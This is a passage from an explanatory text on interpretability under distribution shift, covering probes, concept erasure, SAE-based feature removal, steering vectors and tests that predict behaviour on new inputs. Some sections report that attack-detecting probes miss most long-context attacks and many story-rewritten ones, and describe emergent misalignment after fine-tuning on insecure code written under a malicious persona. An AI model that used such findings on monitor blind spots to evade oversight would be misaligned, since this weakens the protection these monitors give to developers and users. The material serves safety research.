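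The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose an attack takes up 200 tokens that score 5 each, and harmless tokens score −1. If the attack is in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt. An attention probe uses a weighted average that favours relevant tokens, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still add up to more than the weight on the attack.

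Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of combining the scores. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average score | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Attention, weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, highest scores | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
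| Attention, highest average over 10 tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The second and fourth rows are the most informative about the cause. Their probes were trained in the same way as those in the rows above them but combined the token scores differently during use. They caught nearly all the long attacks, so the activations still contained the signal and the probes' weights could detect it.

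The correlation that broke here was between the presence of an attack and a high average score, and it depended on prompt length. An attack makes up much of a short prompt and so raises the average, but in a long prompt the average can stay low even when an attack is present. Taking the highest score instead causes false alarms, because a few of the many harmless tokens are likely to resemble an attack by chance. Averaging over ten tokens at a time reduces both errors.

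Google has since deployed probes based on this work, but better ways of combining scores did not make them reliable under every shift. The probe that averages over ten tokens, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, missed 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 per cent when asked to classify the same prompts, so the probe's errors may be partly due to how hard these attacks are to recognise.

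## Experiments that remove or amplify a feature

To learn whether a network depends on a feature that a probe has found, researchers change the feature's encoding and see how the output changes. This also tests whether features are entangled. If a network encodes birds and backgrounds separately, removing the background encoding should not affect its ability to recognise birds.

The researcher first has to find the feature, and a correlation in the data can spoil that step. Take the earlier toy network, with activations $h = a\,u + b\,v$ for bird $a$ and background $b$, and an output, $3u\cdot h$, that depends only on the bird. Removing $v$ would not affect this output. But a background probe fitted on photos with $a=b$ points along $u+v$, and removing that direction leaves

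$$h' = (a-b)\,(0.8u - 0.2v)$$

On every ordinary photo $a-b$ is zero, so the network loses the information about the bird along with the background. Its output is now $2.4(a-b)$, which depends on both, although the network did not use the background before the attempt to remove it.

### Two removal methods that rely on probes

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that removal can fail in this way even if the correlation is imperfect and the unwanted concept has its own clean encoding. The paper's lemma assumes that some activations encode the concept, say gender, and others encode the main task, say profession. A probe could predict gender perfectly from the gender activations alone. Yet the max-margin probe also puts weight on the profession activations if profession correctly predicts gender for the examples nearest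 the gender-only probe's boundary.

The reason is the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described, which arises here under weaker assumptions. A small weight on profession moves the examples nearest the decision boundary away from it. The other examples are far enough from the boundary that they don't limit the margin, so the margin grows.

The lemma undermines two ways of removing a concept:

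- **Null-space projection** fits a linear probe for the concept, removes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats.
- **Adversarial removal** trains a representation together with a main classifier and a probe, and rewards it when the classifier succeeds and the probe fails.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the first projection either mixes concept features with main-task features or damages the main-task features, and that further projections can destroy everything in the representation. For adversarial removal, they prove that the main classifier can have a larger margin on a representation that still contains the concept than on one that doesn't, while the probe performs equally well on both.

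They tested both methods on four tasks. One was to detect contradictions between sentences, with negation words such as "never" as the unwanted concept. Two used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. The last was an artificial task of spotting number words, with sentence length as the concept. For null-space projection, they began with a classifier trained on examples with the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help it predict the label. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged.

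Repeated projection instead reduced the number-word classifier to chance accuracy, and did so faster when the correlation was stronger. The contradiction classifier also fell to chance accuracy whenever the task and concept labels were correlated, and the tweet classifiers fell below 60 per cent accuracy.

In practice, people stop projecting when the main classifier's accuracy starts to drop. In the artificial task, with labels that agreed 80 per cent of the time, stopping there left a classifier whose predicted probability shifted by about 25 percentage points when a sentence's length changed. The shift was smaller before the removal, so the classifier had become more dependent on length.

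Adversarial removal reduced the contradiction classifier's reliance on negation words but left much of it in place, and it made no significant difference on the tweets. In the artificial task, it introduced a reliance that ordinary training had not produced. The probe's accuracy was a poor guide to these effects. If gender and profession agree in 80 per cent of examples, a probe can predict gender with 80 per cent accuracy from profession alone, so a representation can produce that score whether or not it encodes gender.

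These results also show that amnesic probing, which infers that a network uses a concept if removing the concept lowers its accuracy, can be wrong. The clean classifiers had not used the concept, yet they lost accuracy when it was removed. The proofs assume a frozen representation and idealised training, but the experiments did not depend on those assumptions.

### What later erasure methods changed

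Newer methods such as LEACE (2023) replace the repeated probes with a single calculated change. LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations that removes all their linear correlation with the concept's labels. This avoids gradually destroying the representation, but such methods still need labels for the concept, as Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026).

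Erasing a feature using its labels also affects any feature correlated with those labels. If $a=b$ throughout the toy data, erasing one feature erases the other. With 5 per cent of exceptions, $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.9, and the only combination uncorrelated with $b$ is a multiple of $a-0.9b$, which is 19 times as large on the exceptions as on ordinary photos. The bird signal survives, but it is very weak on ordinary photos, which are the most common. Fitting the erasure on balanced data would remove only $v$, but that again requires data without the correlation.

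### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried to remove a spurious feature without any labelled exceptions. They used short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

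1. Train a linear classifier on a language model's activations, using the skewed biographies. The model was Pythia-70M, which is very small.
2. Estimate how much each SAE latent affects the classifier's answers, and keep the important ones. There were 67.
3. Read the texts that activate each latent most strongly, look at which words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
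4. Set the irrelevant latents to zero. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
5. If desired, retrain the linear classifier on the same skewed biographies with those latents still at zero.

In the table, the gender column gives the percentage of answers that match the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

| Method | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
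| Similarity to 20 chosen keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing gender left the classifier able to recognise professions, an ability that gender had obscured. The network had encoded both features in a form that the dictionary could separate. The latents that people chose performed as well on average as latents chosen automatically using balanced labels, and better on the worst group. Choosing neurons by hand was not practical because the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

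The method still used information from outside the skewed biographies, whose labels cannot distinguish nursing from being a woman. Marks and colleagues had trained their SAEs on the Pile, a large general text collection that mentions women in many contexts unrelated to nursing, and they read examples from it to interpret the latents. They also knew that a latent that responds to "RN" is related to a person's job and that one promoting "husband" and "née" is not.

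The result therefore depended heavily on human judgement. Conditions were favourable because gender is a familiar concept and the researchers had planted the correlation themselves. A reader would have found it much harder to reject something like the colour-channel difference that misled the cat and dog classifier.

Later studies improved the method on the same biographies. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that dictionaries specialised for a subject area raised accuracy in classifying professions by 1.7 per cent. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task on three language models, using a faster method that matched SHIFT with fewer latents. Neither result shows how well people would recognise a less obvious spurious feature.

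### Latents that respond to one concept but affect several

*From Isolation to Entanglement* tests whether latents that respond to only one concept also affect only that concept. The researchers generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often positive sentiment and science occurred together. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations for these sentences. Most latents responded mainly to one concept.

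They then raised the latent most correlated with each concept and used probes on the network's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. The intended concept increased, but so did several unrelated ones. Their selectivity score divides a latent's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on the values of other concepts. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the average score fell from 0.84 to 0.53 as the planted correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9. On Gemma-2-2B the score rose instead, from 0.45 to 0.67, so correlation in the dictionary's training data does not seem to be the main cause of the unintended effects.

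A score of 0.5 corresponds to an average side effect only about a quarter as large as the intended effect, because there were about eight other values. The researchers also set each latent to five times its highest normal activity, which could itself cause side effects.

When the researchers raised two latents together, the effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of the latents' separate effects. So a lack of interaction between two latents is not evidence that each affects only its own concept. The paper also cites a finding that the latents that best detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that best control it in the output.

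### Blocking a direction during training

SHIFT edits a classifier after training. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to stop a language model from learning to rely on an unwanted concept in the first place. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower dataset.) As *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the procedure, the researcher fine-tunes the model once and compares its activations before and after. The researcher then interprets the main directions of change, or SAE latents, and selects those that correspond to the unwanted concept. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the selected directions, a second round of fine-tuning replaces each activation vector by

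$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

The model can then learn the task only through other directions.

One test used emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful training. A 32-billion-parameter coding model learned to write insecure code from examples written by a second model. The second model had been told to hide the flaws as a malicious programmer would, so every example combined the task with a malicious persona. In an earlier experiment, the same insecure code did not cause wider misalignment when the examples presented it as educational, which suggests that the persona matters more than the code.

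Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare concept ablation with their own method, GRASP. They argue that the aim should be to remove the new correlation and leave the feature alone, because the model may need the feature for legitimate purposes. GRASP first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way. At each place where this changes the weights, it finds the strongest pattern in the change, described by a direction $v$ that the weights read from and a direction $u$ that they write to. It discards the fine-tuned weights, starts again, and removes the same pattern from every gradient $g$:

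$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top$$

The model keeps what it already encoded along these directions but can barely learn to rely on them more. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers to general questions that were misaligned and the percentage of code completions that were insecure. Insecure completions count as success at this task. Before fine-tuning, 39.9 per cent of completions were insecure.

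| Training | Misaligned answers (%) | Insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| Concept ablation, chosen principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| Concept ablation, chosen SAE latents | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, one pass through the data | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, two passes | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0 | 92.3 |

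Concept ablation reduced misalignment in both versions but somewhat reduced task performance. GRASP did better on both measures, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues appear to have taken the concept ablation figures from the original paper instead of running that method themselves. The results for the labelled direction also call for caution, because misalignment returned during the second pass. They suggest that the model had come to encode the persona along new directions.

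GRASP does not require a person to choose directions, but it assumes that the unwanted feature follows one consistent pattern, that the task is varied, and that the link between them is unlikely under the original model. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly meet these conditions. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP cut the misalignment rate from 2.7 to 0.5 per cent, or from about 20 to about 4 of 800 answers.

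A comparison in the medical experiment supports the argument for preserving the feature. Removing the same direction from the finished model's activations reduced misalignment to 0.3 per cent, but the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 general questions. Its average score for following the training task on medical questions also fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5, while GRASP left that score unchanged.

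Researchers can also amplify the unwanted feature during training. Preventative steering does this by adding a vector for the trait to the model's activations. The training examples then push the weights less towards producing the trait, much as a model learns other features less when one feature already explains the labels.

### A detection mask that overrides the image

Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, investigated a naturally occurring correlation. AION-1, a network trained on more than 200 million astronomical objects, can take as input both a telescope image and a mask marking the pixels where the survey's software detected a source. In training, the mask usually matches the light in the image, but the software sometimes misses a galaxy.

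Kendiukhov changed the mask but not the image. Moving the mask by 25 pixels lowered the median brightness estimate from 6.71 to 1.55 units, although the image still contained all the galaxy's light. Estimates of size, shape and distance changed too. The mask's effects were 110 to 4,400 times as large as those of a control in which Kendiukhov altered a sky coordinate that should not matter.

The network might have been adding up the light inside the mask, or using the mask to decide whether a galaxy was present. Further edits to the mask favoured the second explanation. Shrinking it by 5 pixels made the estimate collapse, but enlarging it by 10 pixels had little effect. In images of overlapping galaxies, extending the mask to include the neighbours' light left the estimate almost unchanged.

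To look for a cause inside the network, Kendiukhov averaged its activations for 256 objects with correct masks and subtracted the average for the same objects with displaced masks. Adding this difference back at the sixth of twelve layers restored 46 per cent of the lost brightness, against 5 per cent for a random vector of the same length, so one direction carries a substantial part of the effect. Kendiukhov intervened at only one layer, so the experiment doesn't show where the network computes the effect. Stronger interventions were less informative, since at twice the strength the difference restored 89 per cent but a random vector restored 66 per cent.

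Redshift, the stretching of light by the expansion of the universe, indicates how far away a galaxy is. The effect on distances matters because cosmologists group galaxies by redshift and need an accurate average for each group. The survey's software had failed to detect the target galaxy in 3.68 per cent of 5,000 real images. Kendiukhov gave the same share of galaxies in a test sample masks from real misses, and repeated this 40 times with different galaxies. In the worst-affected group, the typical error was 0.71 times the limit set for a major sky survey, and 12 of the 40 runs exceeded the limit. Realistic errors in the mask's position could raise the error to as much as 8.3 times the limit. Leaving out the mask removed the problem without measurably reducing accuracy.

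The estimated error depended heavily on the choice of masks. Blank masks would have put it at 2.7 times the limit, but none of the real misses had a blank mask. An intervention that creates unrealistic inputs can badly misstate how much a shift will matter.

### Why most dictionaries lost to a subtraction

Kendiukhov also trained 15 SAEs on the sixth layer, with different widths, sparsity levels and random initializations, and built a steering vector from the latents in each SAE that fired most selectively when the mask was correct. Each vector had the same length as the difference of averages.

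| Steering vector | Lost brightness restored (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.4 |
| SAE latents, range over 15 dictionaries | 26.0–74.7 |
| SAE latents, median | 52.2 |
| Difference of averages | 64.3 |
| Principal components | 68.1–73.4 |

These figures come from a separate test and aren't comparable with the 46 per cent above. Thirteen of the 15 dictionaries did worse than the difference of averages, but all 15 beat the random vector, so the selected latents carried some of the signal. The difference of averages captures the whole average change that the mask produces, while a few latents may miss parts of it that the dictionary has spread over other latents. Kendiukhov also selected latents by how they fired rather than by their effect on the output, and the two often differ.

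Dictionaries that reconstructed activations more accurately did not steer better. The most accurate one restored 53.5 per cent of the brightness, and the one that steered best was less accurate than most. Changing only the random start moved the result by up to 18 percentage points, more than the gap between the median dictionary and the difference of averages. A study that trains a single dictionary could therefore, by chance, reach either conclusion about which method works better. Kendiukhov's conclusion is based on one network, one layer and one target.

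### Steering works unevenly across inputs

The difference of averages is also the standard way to build a steering vector for a language model, and this use has its own problems. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested it on 40 datasets of two-option questions about behaviours such as willingness to be corrected. They added each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour. Steerability is the slope of this preference against strength, so a rise from −1 to 2 over the whole range gives a steerability of 1. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

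The average over a dataset often hid large differences between questions. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Some of the variation depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels when they built the vectors, so an average preference for one letter should have cancelled out. Evidently, the model still responded differently to the same vector depending on the answer format.

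They also applied vectors under changed instructions, for example when the system prompt encouraged a behaviour and the user discouraged it. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original instructions tended to stay easy to steer under the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B. But vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback because developers mostly want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't show by itself.

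Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 of these datasets to look for the cause. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. It worked best when the individual differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the steering vector. This suggests that steering fails when the model does not encode a behaviour along one consistent direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also reports that separation between the groups predicts successful steering across several model families.

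Other follow-ups point to further causes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) attributes 30 to 90 per cent of steering failures, depending on the kind of concept, to prompts whose activations point against the steering direction. The paper interprets this as the model not encoding the concept for those prompts, though the model might encode it along another direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) traces erratic effects to a few directions that later layers are extremely sensitive to. Removing the components along those directions from steering vectors improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested.

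Most of this evidence comes from short answers, and moving to longer tasks is itself a distribution shift. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 steering vectors built from prompts that asked for a particular style. The same vectors produced much weaker traits when researchers used them for summaries and emails.

### From familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones

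An intervention on familiar inputs may miss a dependence that appears only when other evidence is absent. When Kendiukhov gave AION-1 a galaxy's spectrum, a detailed record of its light by wavelength, swapping the mask changed the redshift estimate by only 0.003 standard deviations. Without a spectrum, the same swap changed it by 0.312. A researcher who tested only galaxies with spectra would have concluded that the mask hardly affects redshift estimates.

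The data used to choose which latents to remove set a similar limit. The gender result covers new combinations of gender and profession but not new signs of gender, because SHIFT considers only latents that affect answers on the skewed biographies. If new biographies revealed gender in a way that was rare in the skewed ones, such as by mentioning membership of a women's sports team, the relevant latent might not have been among the 67.

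A steering direction can also work near the inputs that produced it and fail elsewhere. Tan and colleagues point out that smooth functions look linear over a small enough region, so success on familiar prompts is weak evidence that a model encodes a concept along the same direction everywhere. In the chakras conversation, a steering direction came to have the opposite effect, so the model apparently did not encode the concept along the same direction throughout.

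*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could produce. The activations that prompts can produce are separate points in activation space, so almost any change, however small, lands between them. The theorem doesn't establish that the network behaves abnormally there. But a steering experiment still shows only how the network responds to an artificial state. To find out whether the network ever behaves the same way without steering, researchers need real inputs that change the feature.

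## Explanations tested by predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine article "el" when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would make the model biased, or to men, which would not. Silencing the neuron on these data can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same effect. A sentence about a female doctor could, because the neuron should fire only if it responds to doctors.

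Researchers can test any explanation of a network in the same way. They form the explanation from familiar inputs only, look for inputs on which it and its rivals predict different behaviour, and check which prediction is correct. Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be predictive in this sense, as well as falsifiable and reproducible. They judge that none of four common families of methods, including SAEs and probes, yet meets all three standards. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that only a few studies had tested a circuit, a group of network parts that together perform a task, on prompts outside the format used to find it.

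### Simplified networks that stop matching the original

A verbal explanation can be too vague to test. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, an early systematic warning, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) turned explanations into simplified networks and ran them alongside the original networks.

In one study, researchers trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. After `([`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `]`. An attention head in these networks gives each earlier position a weight and draws information from those positions in proportion. It compares a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each earlier one, and a larger dot product means more weight. The second-layer head gave the most weight to the most recent bracket that was still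 open.

Researchers often interpret such vectors by plotting them along the few directions in which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues ran the network using only those directions. With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from the training data. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so a researcher who relied on the simplification would have underestimated how well the network handles new structures. Replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster caused similar errors.

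The simplified vectors still showed whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but they represented the exact depth less clearly, so the head tended to pick a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. The odd-even distinction was usually enough for familiar structures.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. The attention head normally puts almost all its weight on one bracket, so Friedman and colleagues made it put all its weight there. The simplified version closely matched the original on both familiar and new structures. On brackets nested more than ten deep, however, the original got about 75 per cent of the closing brackets right and the simplified version did slightly better. The original often gave the correct bracket the most weight, but the weight on other brackets interfered. Since this simplification was not fitted to any data, more varied data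 would not have corrected it.

The same problem appeared in larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The problem was worst for a head that helps to copy words from earlier in the code. After they reduced its vectors from 64 dimensions to 16, the network agreed with the original on 75 per cent of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61 per cent in the new languages. The disagreement on Java was already some warning of the problem, whereas the four-dimensional bracket network had shown no such sign on familiar data.

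The simplified code networks did about as well on Java with deeper nesting, so not every shift caused a gap. Perhaps this is because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The experiments simplified one component at a time. Explanations of whole circuits simplify several, so they could have larger errors.

### Two rules for one set of brackets

An explanation that doesn't reproduce all of a network's outputs might still predict which general rule the network will follow. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) tested this on 270 small transformers they had trained to classify strings of up to 40 round brackets as valid or invalid.

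Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before its partner has opened. This means that the depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, is never negative at any position.

Half the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The test strings satisfied only the counting rule. One such string is `())(()`:

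| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The counting rule accepts the string because it has three brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule rejects it because the depth is −1 at the third position.

The transformers had one, two or three layers and differed in weight decay, number of heads, random starting weights and the order of the training data. All reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings, but they differed on the test strings. Sixty-six accepted every test string, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90 per cent of them, and three of those rejected them all.

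Another 18 models accepted test strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones. All 18 had a single layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues think that the behaviour is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

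### Attention patterns that predict the rule

Li and colleagues examined where each head directs its attention at the end of a string, where the model gives its answer. They called a head hierarchical if its weights separated the positions with negative depth from all the others, in at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both. In `())(()`, such a head would give the third bracket either more weight than every other bracket or less. There were two main types:

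- **Violation-detecting heads** give more weight to positions with negative depth.
- **Sign-matching heads** do this only if the string ends at a negative depth, and otherwise favour the remaining positions. The test strings all end at depth zero, so a sign-matching head should give their violations less weight.

The prediction was that a model with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings would follow the nesting rule on the test strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings. Models with such a head made up 68 per cent of all those that did so. The 96 per cent figure slightly overstates the prediction's accuracy, because in one training setting every model leaned towards nesting anyway.

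A harder test compares the heads with other ways of predicting the rule. Li and colleagues first fitted the predictors on 150 randomly chosen models and tested them on the other 120. They then held out all the models with a particular number of layers and weight decay, and tested the predictors on those. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Information used | Random split | New training setting |
|---|---|---|
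| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random split, knowing how a model was trained was more useful than looking inside it. The fall to 0.54 in the last column is weaker evidence for looking inside than it seems, because the models in each held-out group had the same number of layers and the same weight decay. The predictor could therefore rank them only by their number of heads, which made no significant difference to the rule. The 0.73 is better evidence, because it shows that the heads helped to distinguish models with nearly identical training.

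The general statistics included the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. None of them was based on nesting, yet they predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model's internals contain information about its future behaviour, but not the claim that a human-readable interpretation is the best way to extract it.

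On the test strings, 77 per cent of the hierarchical heads still separated negative depths from the others. That figure overstates how well their descriptions stayed accurate, because a quarter of the sign-matching heads became violation-detecting. In a string like `())(()`, these heads gave more attention to the third bracket, although their description predicted less. The prediction about the whole model could be correct even when the description of the head it relied on was wrong.

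### Heads that work against the rule they predict

To find out whether the models used these patterns, Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention equally over all earlier positions. Models whose heads were violation-detecting on the test strings then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but those whose heads were sign-matching followed it more often. The sign-matching heads had been interfering with the rule, even though they were about as strongly associated with it as the violation-detecting heads. Changing one head at a time, or substituting each head's average pattern, gave the same result.

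The result is less surprising for the prediction itself, which used only familiar strings. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on those strings, removing the attention patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. This may be partly because some of the sign-matching heads had become violation-detecting. The sign that predicted nesting thus covered both heads that supported the rule and heads that hindered it.

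Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings. The heads are probably not left over from early training, since weight decay made them more common.

Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but often had a large effect on the test strings. Across models, the two effects correlated at just 0.24. This may be because the models have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar inputs. As with AION-1's detection mask, testing only on familiar inputs could miss what the network relies on for other inputs.

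### Turning English statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 transformers that turn statements into questions. One familiar input is "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving to the front either the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). But for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

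The sign used to predict a model's behaviour on new sentences was a head in the first three layers that gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76 per cent mostly followed the hierarchical rule on new sentences. The reported figures imply that about 8 of the 20 models without one also did. The AUROC was 0.76. Removing these heads' attention patterns changed performance on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average and did not change performance on familiar sentences.

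Li and colleagues call these "Main Auxiliary-Detecting" heads, but in every familiar sentence the main auxiliary is also the first one. The heads could equally be detecting the first auxiliary, as a model following the linear rule would need to do. The association with the hierarchical rule is real either way, but testing on familiar sentences can't determine which name is right.

### Whether causal evidence predicts better

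On the causal ladder described earlier, intervention ranks above association for claims about what a component does. But a signal can help predict behaviour without causing it, just as a falling barometer can indicate a coming storm without producing it.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that causal evidence can nevertheless make predictions more robust. They predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after changes that should not affect the answer, such as typing errors. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

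1. Use interventions on familiar prompts to find the directions that encode an intermediate result on which the answer depends.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record its activations along those directions.
3. Insert these values into the model's runs on several familiar prompts that it answered correctly.
4. Check whether the outputs change as the known mechanism implies. The more consistently they do, the more likely the answer to the new prompt is to be correct.

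For the price task, one of the shifts replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. The AUROCs for predicting correct answers were:

| Method | Familiar prompts | New currency sign |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the causal directions | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probes predicted correctness better than counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts, but much worse after the shift. Fitting a probe to the causal directions helped only a little, so most of counterfactual simulation's advantage came from testing whether the mechanism still worked. Across all five tasks, counterfactual simulation did best on eight of ten shifts. But Huang and colleagues found early-layer representations that had strong causal effects and still predicted correctness poorly. The model probably computes these intermediate results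 correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

Counterfactual simulation runs the model on each new prompt and estimates whether its answer is right. This could help monitor a model in use, but researchers must know at least part of the mechanism. The bracket predictions, by contrast, concern a general rule and use only familiar inputs, so they could give a warning before any new input arrives. Li and colleagues show that a sign can usefully predict a behaviour without contributing to it. They did not test whether it predicts better than causal evidence, such as the effects of removing heads from the same models.

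### Whether the sign would survive a change in training

The link between hierarchical heads and the nesting rule is itself a correlation across a set of trained models, so it could break in a new set, just as the link between birds and backgrounds can break in new photos. The drop in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.73 suggests that the heads predict the rule less well when the number of layers or the weight decay is new. Even that was a mild shift, since all the bracket models learned from the same strings.

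Changing the training data could matter more. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), who developed the training procedure for the question models, found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that the mix of sentences strongly affects which rule a model learns. Models usually learned the hierarchical rule when most sentences had a clause embedded in the middle, and the linear rule when most had a clause at the end. With some mixtures, the models that settled on a rule split between the two depending on their random seed. The 79 question models differed essentially only in their seeds, so training more sets of models on other mixtures would show whether the same heads still predict the rule.

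Understanding why a sign works would give researchers more reason to trust it in a new setting. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a scientific understanding of AI, because someone can predict a property by fitting a curve to past training runs without knowing what produces it. For example, the predictor based on layers, heads and weight decay had the highest AUROC in the random split, but it does not explain how any model classifies brackets.

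### From hundreds of small models to a large one

Li and colleagues could check their sign because they could measure how hundreds of models behaved on new inputs. The bracket models had at most about 153,000 parameters and the question models about 19 million. A developer of a large language model usually has only a few comparable models, trained in different ways. Individual heads also tend to matter less in larger models, so one attention pattern may be less informative about the whole model.

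Li and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing the candidate rules in advance, so they could design strings on which counting and nesting disagree, and look for attention patterns suited to one of them. For most behaviour of a large model, nobody has a list of the rules it might be following. Even in this tiny artificial task, 18 models followed a rule that the researchers had not planned for, judging strings by their first bracket.

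*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition that would apply the test to much larger models. Contestants receive a difficult mathematics problem that a model has solved, and must predict from the model's internals whether it will also solve altered versions, such as one with different side lengths for a triangle. The organisers can generate many versions of each problem, so contestants don't need to know which faulty rule a model might be using.

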